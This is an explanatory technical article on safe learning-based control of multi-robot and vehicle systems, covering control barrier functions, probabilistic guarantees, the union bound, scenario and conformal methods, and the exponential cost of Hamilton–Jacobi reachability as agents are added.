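# Safe learning-based control of many interacting agents: why guarantees weaken as the number of agents grows

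## Agents, learned controllers and what a safety guarantee states

Learning-based control is the branch of control engineering that uses measured data to design controllers for physical systems such as robots, vehicles and power networks. Some researchers in the field try to prove, before a robot moves, that it will not hit anything. They have many methods for doing this with a single machine. When many machines share a space or influence one another, proofs are harder to find and the guarantees are usually weaker, because failure probabilities add up, computations grow exponentially, data run short, local guarantees conflict, and disturbances spread from one machine to the next.

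A controller, also called a policy, measures the state of a system and computes the next input from it. Cruise control reads a car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, adjusts the throttle, and a moment later reads the speed again. This loop of measuring and correcting is feedback. In discrete time, with steps numbered k, engineers write

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k),$$

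where x is the state (the numbers needed to predict what happens next, such as position and speed), u the input, w a disturbance such as wind or sensor noise, f the dynamics and π the policy. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial from October 2026, start from this equation, and nearly everything in their tutorial concerns one such system.

An agent is one decision maker with its own state and its own input. For N of them, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, use

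$$x_i^+ = F(x_i, u_i, d_i, \nu_{ij}(x_j)), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

Here $x_i^+$ is the change in agent i's state over one step (or its rate of change, in continuous time), $d_i$ represents disturbances and modelling errors, and $\nu_{ij}(x_j)$ is the coupling in the dynamics, meaning the influence of another agent j on agent i. The joint state is the list of all agents' states. The state of a robot on a flat floor has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, so ten robots have a joint state of forty numbers.

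Two examples will recur. In the first, robots cross a shared floor, each heading for a goal. A robot's motion depends only on its own motors, so the coupling term is zero, and the robots are linked only by the requirement that they not collide. In the second, cars follow one another in a line. Car i's state includes the gap $D_i$ to the car ahead, which changes at the rate $v_{i-1} - v_i$, the speed of the car ahead minus car i's own speed. The coupling is now part of the dynamics, so when the first car brakes, the second car's state changes whether or not its controller acts.

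Engineers may use data to learn the dynamics, the policy or a certificate. To learn the dynamics, they typically keep a known physical model and fit only the remainder. They may learn the policy by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or by copying an expert. A certificate is a function whose properties, once checked, prove that the system is safe or stable. What can be proved depends heavily on which of these is learned. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the main families of methods against the guarantees each supports. Learned linear models can support robust constraint satisfaction, but the entry for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without any model of the dynamics, is "none intrinsic".

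### Safe sets and forward invariance

The safe set S contains the joint states that count as acceptable. For the robots on the floor it is

$$S = \{\, x : \|p_i - p_j\| > r_s \ \text{for all } i \neq j \,\},$$

with $p_i$ the position of robot i and $r_s$ the smallest permitted distance. Ten robots make 45 pairs, so this short formula holds 45 conditions. Garg and colleagues separate global properties of this sort, which need the states of several agents, from local ones such as a speed limit or the distance to a fixed obstacle, which each agent can check by itself.

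A system can be in an acceptable state and still be unable to avoid an unacceptable one. A robot ten centimetres from a wall and moving towards it at two metres per second has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time. Proofs therefore use a smaller set C inside S that is forward invariant, meaning that a system starting in C never leaves it. Because C lies inside S, such a system is safe for all time.

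How does one check invariance without simulating forever? The mathematician Nagumo gave an answer in the 1940s, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, recount. Describe C by a smooth function h that is non-negative inside C and negative outside. Then, provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, C is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any boundary point. (Ames and colleagues reserve the term "safe set" for C and call the larger set of acceptable states the allowable set. The literature uses both conventions.)

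### The control barrier function, worked for a robot and a wall

Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary, which is late to start correcting. A control barrier function extends the condition to the interior. Take a system whose input enters linearly, $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. The function h is a control barrier function if in every state some available input achieves

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

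where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. Far from the boundary h is large, and the inequality allows it to fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 not at all. With α(h) = γh, h can shrink no faster than the exponential $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which never reaches zero.

The inequality becomes a constraint on the input through the chain rule:

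$$\nabla h(x)^{\top} f(x) + \nabla h(x)^{\top} g(x)\,u \ \ge\ -\gamma h(x).$$

Once the controller has measured x, this line is a linear inequality in u, with every other quantity known. Ames and colleagues state the main theorem: if h is a control barrier function and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, any Lipschitz-continuous controller (roughly, one without jumps or infinitely steep changes) that obeys the inequality keeps the system in C.

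Suppose one robot is driving towards a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed towards the wall, and u its acceleration, which the motors limit to between −a and +a. The dynamics are $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = u$. The candidate h = d fails because its derivative, −v, does not contain u, so no choice of input can make the inequality true at that instant. Stronger motors would not help; *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a case with the same defect even with unlimited actuation.

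Ames and colleagues describe a way out. Pick a backup manoeuvre, here full braking, and let h be the smallest distance from the wall that the robot would reach if it started the manoeuvre now. Braking from speed v at rate a takes v²/(2a) metres, so

$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

This is non-negative exactly when the robot can still stop in time. Its derivative is $-v - (v/a)u$, which does contain u. Putting that into the barrier inequality and solving for u gives, for a robot moving towards the wall,

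$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With a = 2 m/s², γ = 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the stopping distance is one metre, and the constraint is as follows.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | +2 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

Full braking makes the derivative of h exactly zero, so it satisfies the inequality whenever h is non-negative. A permitted input therefore exists at every state in C. This is easy to arrange for one robot and one wall, but when several constraints apply at once, such an input may not exist.

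For systems that advance in steps, the condition applies to the change in h from one step to the next, $h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) \ge -\alpha(h(x_k))$, and α(r) must also never exceed r. The reasoning is the same, but the constraint on u may no longer be linear.

### Safety filters

A safety filter puts the inequality to work. Some other controller proposes an input $u_{\text{des}}$, and the filter applies the nearest input that satisfies the barrier condition:

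$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier inequality.}$$

The wall robot's filter passes the proposed acceleration if it is below the bound in the table, and otherwise substitutes the bound. In general, the filter solves a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle quickly. Filters suit learning because the safety proof depends only on the filter, so $u_{\text{des}}$ can come from a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a reinforcement learner that had to swing up a pole on a moving cart while keeping the cart between two position limits. With a barrier filter active throughout training, the cart respected the limits, and the learner reached high scores after fewer trials than without the filter. This is a textbook task, so filters may not speed up learning in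 other tasks.

For the line of cars, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where v is the follower's speed and τ a minimum time gap. The filter's constraint on the follower's acceleration is then

$$u \le \frac{v_{\text{lead}} - v + \gamma(D - \tau v)}{\tau}.$$

The leader's speed appears in the follower's constraint, so the follower must measure it or receive it by radio. At 20 m/s with τ = 1.5 s and a gap of 30 m, h is zero, and if both cars travel at the same speed, the constraint only prevents the follower from accelerating. If a car doing 10 m/s pulls in 30 m ahead, the follower has to brake at 6.7 m/s². If its brakes can manage only 5 m/s², no available input satisfies the constraint, and h is not a valid barrier function for a road where this can happen. Whether one agent's certificate is valid can therefore depend on what another agent is able to do.

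Barrier functions have two main alternatives. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest set of states from which the system can be kept safe, usually on a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A predictive safety filter looks at each step for a short backup trajectory that ends in a small set already known to be invariant, so it does not need to compute a large set in advance. It passes the proposed input if such a trajectory exists. All three methods need more than correct optimisation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, corrective actions that are physically possible, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

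### Three kinds of guarantee

"Safe" can refer to guarantees of very different strength. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank these guarantees using a constraint function c, which is at most zero when the system satisfies the constraint.

The strongest guarantee is that c ≤ 0 at every time step, for every disturbance within a stated bound. The wall robot has such a guarantee, provided its brakes deliver the deceleration a. The guarantee is not probabilistic, but the bound has to cover the worst case, and a generous bound makes the robot's motion overly conservative.

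A probabilistic guarantee requires c ≤ 0 with probability at least p. Brunke and colleagues apply this condition to each time step separately, so a system that is safe with probability 99.9% at each step may still average one violation in every run of a thousand steps. A joint condition, which requires all the steps of a run to be safe together with probability 99.9%, is far stronger. Schoellig and colleagues show how caution can reduce performance in an example with a simulated car on unknown bumpy ground. The controller learned the ground from data and kept its predicted speed below the limit by a margin of β standard deviations. The car broke the limit when there was no margin. Setting β = 2 reduced the violations but worsened performance, which improved again with additional data from a stretch that the car had not sampled.

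The weakest promise concerns only an average. In a constrained Markov decision process, the usual setting for safe reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a cost to unsafe events and requires

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c(x_k,u_k)\Big] \le d,$$

where d is a budget. (Here c is a cost, zero when nothing goes wrong, and no longer a constraint that must stay below zero.) Let each collision on the shared floor cost 1 and set the budget at 0.1 per run. A policy under which two robots collide in every tenth run meets the budget exactly. So does a policy that is spotless in 99 runs out of a hundred and produces ten collisions in the remaining one. Neither breaks the guarantee, because the guarantee never excluded individual collisions.

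Discounting can weaken the guarantee further. Reinforcement learning commonly multiplies the cost at step k by a factor such as 0.99^k, so that later events count for less. A collision at step 500 then adds only about 0.007 to the total, so a policy that causes one such collision in every run would still satisfy the discounted budget of 0.1. Without discounting, if each violation has a cost of at least 1, Markov's inequality implies that a budget d below 1 limits the probability of any violation in a run to at most d. The inequality gives no useful bound when d is 1 or more.

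### Who decides, and whether anyone arrives

Multi-agent systems also differ in where decisions are computed. Garg and colleagues call a system centralised if one node collects all the data and decides for everyone, decentralised if each agent decides from its own observations without communicating, and distributed if each agent also uses messages from others. They warn that usage varies, and that many authors write "decentralised" for agents that exchange messages. A common hybrid in reinforcement learning is to train the policies centrally, with access to the joint state, and then deploy them with only local information.

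The difference shows up as soon as one writes down a barrier for two robots. Suppose each robot sets its velocity directly, and take $h_{ij} = \|p_i - p_j\|^2 - r_s^2$. The barrier inequality becomes

$$2(p_i - p_j)^{\top}(u_i - u_j) \ge -\gamma h_{ij}.$$

The safety constraint for a pair of robots depends on both robots' inputs. A central computer can choose the two inputs together, but a robot acting on its own has to assume something about the other, such as that it will hold its velocity or give way. The most cautious assumption is that the other robot will chase it. In *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify the constraint's dependence on several agents' information as the obstacle to a fully distributed scheme. In their method, each agent estimates the states of the others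 and enforces a modified constraint that, when satisfied, guarantees the original is satisfied too. They prove that this keeps the group safe and illustrate the method in a simulation.

Agents must also reach their goals. Computer scientists, following Leslie Lamport's work of 1977, distinguish safety (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness (something good eventually does). Ten robots that never leave their starting positions satisfy safety but not liveness. A safety filter can itself prevent progress. Suppose a round pillar stands exactly between a robot and its goal. At the edge of the permitted region, the nominal controller commands the robot to move straight ahead, but the nearest permitted velocity is zero, so the robot stays where it is. Two robots that meet head-on can stop each other in the same way. Control theorists call such resting points undesired equilibria. *Control Barrier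 Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies them alongside limit cycles, in which the system circles forever, and trajectories that grow without bound. The combined controller of Ames and colleagues prioritizes safety when it conflicts with progress, because a slack variable allows the progress condition to be relaxed but not the barrier condition.

### What learning adds to the assumptions

Every guarantee in this field has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the system is safe". Brunke and colleagues state that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure written into the problem. If the wall robot's brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, it needs 1.33 m to stop from 2 m/s. The barrier function still classes 1.2 m as safe, because the proof, though valid, assumes the stronger brakes.

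Classical control assumes that the state is measurable, disturbances stay within bounds and the actuators work as intended, and learning adds further assumptions.

- The error of the learned model must stay within the bound that the proof uses. That bound itself rests on prior choices. When Schoellig and colleagues fitted a terrain profile with the wrong basis functions or badly chosen hyperparameters, the model could be wrong and overconfident at once.
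- The data must represent the states that the system will visit. A policy trained on a fixed data set can steer the system to places where that data set is nearly empty.
- A learned certificate must satisfy its inequality everywhere, while training checks it only at sampled states. Someone has to verify the result separately, and this goes for barrier functions learned for many agents too.
- A network that imitates a slower, proven controller inherits the proof only if the approximation error is accounted for. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, offer a fast learned version of their filter and state openly that the formal guarantee belongs to the exact version.
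- Other agents must behave as they did in the data, or at least as the model of them allows. If they are learning as well, their behaviour may drift after the data collection has ended.

Garg and colleagues give a rough assessment of how often such conditions hold in practice for multi-robot methods. They judge that hand-built filters have guarantees both in theory and in practice, learned certificates and constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning have them only in theory, and unconstrained multi-agent reinforcement learning has none. The filters, however, need known dynamics and often an expert to construct them.

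For single systems, the field has a mature toolkit whose conditions are well understood. The tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues reviews ten years of dedicated conference sessions and 182 papers, some on coordinating several agents, but lists distributed dynamics among the extensions still to come. Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026) address that extension in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*. They observe that learning-based distributed control scales and performs well but lacks formal safety guarantees when unforeseen disturbances occur or the network of agents changes. They propose a safety filter that lets agents join and leave, and they tested it on a platoon of miniature race cars.

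## From one agent's failure probability to the whole system's

A probabilistic guarantee has to specify whose failure it covers. Suppose a run consists of N robots crossing the shared floor once. The per-agent failure probability $p_i$ is the chance that robot i collides with anything during the run. The per-pair probability $p_{ij}$ is the chance that robots i and j collide with each other. The system-wide probability P is the chance of at least one collision anywhere on the floor. The floor's operator usually cares most about P, because a single collision can stop all the robots.

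Published guarantees and test results often cover only one agent or one pair. In *CoRL-MPPI* (2025), a collision-avoidance method in which each robot plans for itself, a control input counts as safe with respect to another robot if the chance of the two overlapping after the next step is at most δ. This threshold applies to one pair at one step, but a hundred robots form 4,950 pairs, so it could apply about 2.5 million times in a run of 500 steps. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) extends its bound from one prediction step to all H steps by allowing each an error of δ/H, but the result still holds for only one obstacle at a time. Experiments with learned graph barrier functions commonly report a "safety rate", the share of agents that stay safe. If that rate is 99.9% among 1,000 agents, one agent fails per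 run on average. Like an average-cost budget, the rate doesn't show how many runs contain a failure.

### The union bound

Let K be the number of robots that fail in a run. Averages add whether or not the failures are related, so the average of K is the sum of the $p_i$. In a run with any failure K is at least 1, and otherwise it is 0. The chance of a failure therefore cannot exceed the average of K:

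$$P = \Pr(K \ge 1) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}[K] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

This is the union bound. If collisions between robots are the only failures considered, the same argument works for pairs, with the sum taken over all $p_{ij}$.

If robots fail independently, each with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $N$ robots fails is exactly $P = 1 - (1-p)^N$. The table uses $p = 0.001$. Its last two columns show how small the per-agent or per-pair failure probability must be for the union bound to guarantee a system failure probability of at most 1%.

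| N | P if failures are independent | Union bound | Per-agent limit for P ≤ 1% | Per-pair limit for P ≤ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00000002 |

If each robot is safe in 999 runs out of 1,000, a fleet of 1,000 robots thus has an accident in most runs. The failure limit per pair shrinks even faster as the fleet grows, because 1,000 robots form 499,500 pairs, and each pair may fail in only about 2 of every 100 million runs. Many of those pairs never come near each other, and the designer can leave them out of the count if this can be proved. If each robot can meet at most six others, at most 3,000 pairs remain and the limit rises to about 3 in a million.

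The table also assumes that p stays the same as the fleet grows, which is plausible if the floor grows too. On a floor of fixed size, each robot meets more others, so p rises.

### If failures are not independent

However the robots' failures depend on one another, P is at least as large as the largest single $p_i$, since the system fails whenever that robot does, and at most as large as the sum of the $p_i$. Both extremes can occur. If all robots get their position from one radio beacon and collide exactly when it breaks down, P is 0.001 whether there are ten robots or a thousand. If instead the fleet sometimes contains one defective battery and only the robot that gets it fails, two robots never fail in the same run, so P equals the sum.

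Most real cases lie in between. If the floor is wet in one run out of a hundred, and each robot fails with probability 0.1 on a wet floor and never on a dry one, the per-agent probability is again 0.001. For 100 robots, P is about 0.01, roughly a tenth of the value under independence, but when something goes wrong, about ten robots fail at once. A system with a low overall failure probability can therefore still have large accidents.

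Physical collisions allow a smaller correction to the bound. If robots can fail only by colliding with one another, at least two fail whenever one does, so the probability that any robot fails is at most half the sum of the individual failure probabilities.

Proving that failures are independent improves little on the union bound. At N = 100, the exact value under independence is 0.095 and the union bound is 0.1, and the two get closer as the probabilities shrink. Only strong positive dependence, as with the beacon, makes P much smaller than the sum, and a designer can rarely prove in advance that failures will coincide that closely. The alternative is to measure P directly.

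### What a clean series of tests shows

Suppose a tester runs the complete system n times, independently, and records only whether anything failed in each run. If P were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most $0.99^n$, which is 0.0495 for n = 299. After 299 clean runs, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that P is below 1%, regardless of the number of agents. If the test plan allows one failure, the same claim requires 473 runs. Showing with the same confidence that P is below one in a million requires about three million clean runs.

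This avoids the union bound, but every run must contain all N robots. With N = 1,000, the 299 runs contain 299,000 robot journeys, but the tester cannot count them as independent tests, because robots in the same run share the floor, the radio channel and possibly the fault. Simulation makes such runs practical, but the resulting claim is then about the simulator.

The runs must also come from the conditions of actual use, with the same mix of starting positions, loads, surfaces and human behaviour. Tests on a dry floor do not show how safe the robots are on a wet one. The result also does not extend to N + 1 robots, because one more robot changes the routes of the others and, on a crowded floor, may turn slow traffic into a jam. Extrapolating requires an assumption about how the robots affect each other, which the test data do not supply.

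Compare this with an engineer who has 100 different components, tests each on its own, and wants to make the same claim about the assembled system. By the union bound, each component may fail with probability at most 0.0001. The engineer must divide the confidence as well, because any of the 100 test series could pass a bad component by luck, so each may do so with probability at most 0.0005. The number of clean runs per component is then

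$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0005}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 76{,}000,$$

or 7.6 million in total. Dividing the risk accounts for nearly all of the increase: it multiplies the count by 100, while dividing the confidence multiplies it by about 2.5, since confidence enters only through a logarithm.

Component tests can still be the better choice. They can run in parallel on cheap rigs, and if the 100 components are copies of one design, one series of about 30,000 runs covers them all. But the rig has to reproduce the conditions the component will meet inside the system. For the line of cars, these include every way the car ahead might brake, so the tester needs a description of how the other agents behave before testing the first one.

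### Choosing a design from sampled constraints

These tests check a controller that somebody has already finished. The scenario approach uses samples to choose the controller and still bounds the failure probability of the result. Let x be a list of d numbers that the designer may choose, such as feedback gains, and let c(x) be a cost. Ideally x would satisfy the safety constraint $g(x,w) \le 0$ for every possible value of the uncertainty w. The scenario approach imposes the constraint only for n sampled values:

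$$\min_{x \in \mathbb{R}^d} c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x, w^{(k)}) \le 0, \quad k = 1, \dots, n.$$

Each sample is called a scenario. A scenario can be a single number or, for predictive controllers, a sequence of disturbances over the prediction horizon (*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, 2026). The risk V(x) is the probability that a new scenario violates the constraint. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for such problems, uses this definition and bounds the risk without requiring further samples or knowledge of their distribution.

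For convex problems, a sufficient number of scenarios is

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right),$$

as *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) states it in slightly different notation. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the samples, the chosen design then has a risk of at most ε.

The number of decision variables matters because it limits how many of the sampled constraints determine the solution of a convex problem. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) explains that the number of these support constraints never exceeds the number of variables. For example, if we minimise a linear cost in the plane under a thousand linear constraints, the optimum typically sits in a corner where two of them meet, and removing the other 998 would not change it. The remaining samples act like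 tests, because the design satisfies them even though they did not shape it. With more variables, more samples go into shaping the design and fewer are left as evidence.

With ε = 0.01 and β equal to one in a million, the formula requires about 4,760 scenarios when d = 10. If each of 100 robots has ten gains of its own and a central computer tunes them all together, d is 1,000 and the number rises to about 202,800. Each additional robot adds 2,000 scenarios, and every scenario has to describe the uncertainty of the entire fleet. If all robots share the same ten gains, d stays at 10 regardless of the number of robots. Raising the confidence by making β ten times smaller adds only about 460 scenarios.

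The standard formula is only a sufficient condition. *Margin theory* gives an alternative in which the number of scenarios grows with the square of 1/ε. In an example with ε = 0.03, this alternative requires fewer scenarios than the standard formula when d is 573 or more.

Convexity is a serious restriction for robots on a floor, because the set of collision-free paths is not convex. A robot may pass another on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths runs straight through it. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* points out that without convexity nobody can bound the number of support constraints in advance, so the designer has to solve the problem first and count them afterwards. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) sets out this version, in which the bound on the risk depends on the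 "complexity" of the solved problem, the size of the smallest set of scenarios that supports the solution. Higher complexity gives a weaker guarantee, and the designer learns which guarantee the data support only after collecting them.

### Shared and private samples

*Distributed constrained optimization and consensus in uncertain networks via proximal minimization* (2016) analyzes the bound when many agents solve such a problem together and must agree on one decision, each with its own constraint. If all agents use the same scenarios, they are solving a single scenario problem, so the bound on the risk of violating any constraint does not depend on the number of agents, provided the number of support constraints stays the same.

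If each agent keeps its data private, a simple proof bounds each agent's risk separately and adds the results, so the total bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. This is too pessimistic because it assumes that every agent contributes d support constraints, when the whole problem has at most d. The paper therefore takes the worst case over all ways of dividing d constraints among the agents.

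The paper's numerical example has six agents with 4,500 private samples each, d = 50 and β = 0.00001. The simple bound on the risk is 0.37 and the refined bound is 0.097, almost ten times the violation rate of about 0.01 observed in 80,000 fresh scenarios. With 17 agents, the simple bound would exceed 1 and become uninformative. If the six agents pooled their 27,000 samples, the paper's formula for common scenarios would lower the bound to about 0.014, but pooling would require more communication and reduce privacy.

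### Conformal prediction: one score for the whole group

Conformal prediction does not need a convex problem. It turns a set of measured errors into a bound on the next one. Take a learned model that predicts where the robots will be, and give each of n calibration runs a score, here the largest prediction error in that run. Sort the scores and let the threshold q be the k-th smallest, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

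If the next run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that the order of all n + 1 runs carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. For 100 calibration runs and α = 0.05, q is the 96th smallest score, and a controller can keep q as extra distance.

Errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the whole run counts as one sample. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this to cover all sampling times in a single system's run at once. For a group, one can take the maximum error over agents as well as sampling times.

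Vlahakis, Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2025), in *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, do this for agents with known linear dynamics and unknown disturbances. Some tasks involve several agents, such as a meeting of three. For each group ν with a task (a single agent counts as a group of one), they measure the size of the group's combined error $e_\nu$ over the run, multiply it by a weight $C_\nu$, and use the largest product as the score. A single threshold q then gives each group its own error radius $q/C_\nu$, and all the groups' errors stay within their radii simultaneously with probability 1 − α. They choose the weights using separate training data, which keeps the calibration valid.

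Their example has ten agents, each with its own task, eleven larger groups with joint tasks, a target of 95% over 100 time steps, and only 100 calibration sequences. The resulting radii are between 0.74 and 0.90. A union bound over all 21 groups would allow each an error of 0.05/21, and the radii would then be infinite, because a finite threshold requires at least 419 sequences. The probability guarantee for the whole specification applies to the version in which one optimisation plans for all agents. In the distributed version, a joint task is either satisfied with the desired probability or "minimally violated", provided that the agents' own optimisation problems have solutions.

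### When the margin changes the behaviour

A robot given a larger safety margin drives differently, and the other robots react. The calibration runs then no longer represent future runs, so the exchangeability assumption fails.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) shows that calibrating once damaged liveness in simulations of two agents, only one of which used a margin from conformal prediction. The allowed failure probability was 0.15, and the single calibration used 1,000 trajectories. The agents deadlocked in one test case, and in another the agent with the margin made a large detour. Recalibrating repeatedly, with 250 trajectories per round, brought the paths close to those without any margin.

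The shift can be small. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) tests a quadcopter that flies among others with learned policies. The target is 90% coverage at 95% confidence, where coverage is the share of runs in which the errors stay within their bounds. The shift between updates stayed small even without the method's correction for it, which the paper attributes to the other quadcopters having been trained together to avoid collisions. The shift may be larger in a fleet whose quadcopters come from several manufacturers and were not trained together. The guarantee also covers only the one quadcopter that plans with this method. If ten quadcopters used such planners, each with a 10% allowance for failure, the union bound on the probability that at least one fails would be 1.

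Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, give each mission one score per class of robot, such as ground vehicles or drones. The sample size is therefore the number of missions, however many robots took part. If all robots in a class must stay within the margin, the score is the largest error among them. If ℓ of them may exceed it, the score is the largest error after setting aside the ℓ worst. To cover all classes jointly, they divide the permitted failure probability by the number of classes, so for a team with two classes they divide it by two, whether the team has six robots or sixty.

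The choice of ℓ changes what the guarantee means. With five robots, ℓ = 1 and 90% mission coverage, a robot picked at random stays within its margin with probability at least 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72. The guarantee can hold even if one robot exceeds its margin in every mission. This may be acceptable for tracking a target, where four good estimates are enough, but it is hardly acceptable for avoiding collisions.

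Their guarantee also has a confidence level for the calibration, so the threshold is higher than in the basic recipe. With 300 missions, 90% coverage and 90% confidence, the threshold is the 278th smallest score instead of the 271st. Such a threshold exists only if $(1-\alpha)^n \le \beta$, where β is the permitted chance that the calibrated threshold falls short of the target coverage. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this requires at least 299 missions, the same number as for clean test runs.

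To handle the changing behaviour, they assume a constant κ that limits how much a mission's score can rise when the margins change. For a single class, the new margin must satisfy

$$r_{\text{new}} \ge q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}|.$$

If κ is 10 and the old margin is too large, one round can remove at most an eleventh of the excess over q. This keeps each step safe, but the process is slow and needs a lot of data. Cherenson and Panagou derive κ from the dynamics in one study, where six drones carry a load. In the other two they list the values they used, up to 11.6, and the guarantees there depend on those values being right.

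All three studies are simulations with a coverage target of 90%. The six load-carrying drones reached 99.9% and 96.1% coverage for their two classes. In the formation study, 24 robots flew or drove in four teams of six, over ten rounds of 300 missions each. Coverage stayed above 90% for both classes while the margins shrank. Coverage here refers to the error of the learned acceleration model. For collisions with obstacles, the plots show the fraction of robots that avoided them, which is a per-agent rate.

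Cherenson and Panagou also tried calibrating each robot by itself. In the formation study, the drones' coverage then fell below the team target after the fifth round, which they take as evidence that calibration must account for coupling. They may be right, but multiplying the individual probabilities could explain much of the shortfall. Three drones that each stay within their margin 90% of the time will all do so in only 73% of missions if their errors are independent. For the ground vehicles, of which only two out of three had to succeed, the same assumptions give 97%, and Cherenson and Panagou report no shortfall. In the tracking study, where four out of five robots had to succeed, the figure is 92%, and coverage dipped below target only briefly, for the ground vehicles.

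## Why exact safety computation grows exponentially with the agents

Unlike guarantees from samples, which always permit some probability of failure, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability guarantees safety with certainty if the dynamics are known and the disturbances stay within a stated bound. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) note in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the method handles nonlinear dynamics, adversarial disturbances and sets of any shape. However, the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and every additional agent adds more of them.

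### From the unsafe set to the value function

The computation starts from the unsafe set, described by a function g that is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside. For the robot and the wall, g is the distance d. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, the unsafe set contains all states in which two aircraft are within five miles of each other.

The next object is a larger set, the backward reachable tube. It contains every state from which the system enters the unsafe set within the time horizon T if the disturbance acts as badly as it can, whatever the controller does. To find it, one computes a value function, loosely written as

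$$V(x,t) = \max_{u}\ \min_{w}\ \min_{s \in [t,T]} g(x(s)).$$

V is the smallest value of g along the trajectory when the controller acts to maximize that value and the disturbance acts to minimize it. The tube contains the states where V is zero or negative. In the aircraft example, the disturbance is the other pilot. The theory assumes that this pilot can react instantly to the first pilot's input, so the guarantee covers anything the other aircraft might do.

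The wall robot's best option is full braking. Over a long enough horizon its value function is therefore $d - v^2/(2a)$ whenever it moves towards the wall, which is the barrier function derived earlier. Few systems have such a formula. A solver usually places a grid over the state space, sets V = g at time T, and works backwards in short steps of length δ:

$$V(x, t-\delta) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_u \min_w V\big(x + \delta f(x,u,w),\, t\big) \Big\}.$$

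Take a = 2 m/s², a speed of 2 m/s and δ = 0.1 s. After 0.1 s of full braking, a robot that starts 10 cm from the wall would be 9 cm past the wall's surface, so V turns negative there in the first backward step. At 50 cm this takes three steps. Beyond one metre it never happens. As δ shrinks, the recursion becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi equation,

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\Big\{0,\ \max_u \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w)\Big\} = 0.$$

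The solution also gives the controller, which applies the maximising input at each state. For a vehicle that only steers, this input is full left or full right, depending on the sign of one derivative. Each grid point therefore takes little computation, and the total is large because there are so many points.

### Counting the grid points

Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016), in *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, consider vehicles that move in a plane at constant speed and choose only their turn rate. Each has two position coordinates and a heading. Whether two of them collide depends only on their relative position and heading, so a pair needs three numbers instead of six, and N vehicles need 3(N − 1). With 50 grid points per dimension, the grid has these sizes:

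| Vehicles | Dimensions | Grid points | Memory at 8 bytes per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 125,000 | 1 megabyte |
| 3 | 6 | 16 billion | 125 gigabytes |
| 4 | 9 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 16 petabytes |
| 10 | 27 | 7 × 10⁴⁵ | 6 × 10⁴⁶ bytes |

Each further vehicle multiplies the grid by 125,000, so even a computer a thousand times larger could not handle one more. Fifty points per dimension is also rather coarse, since neighbouring points on a floor 100 metres wide lie two metres apart. If the floor has a fixed pillar, absolute positions matter again, and even two vehicles need all six dimensions.

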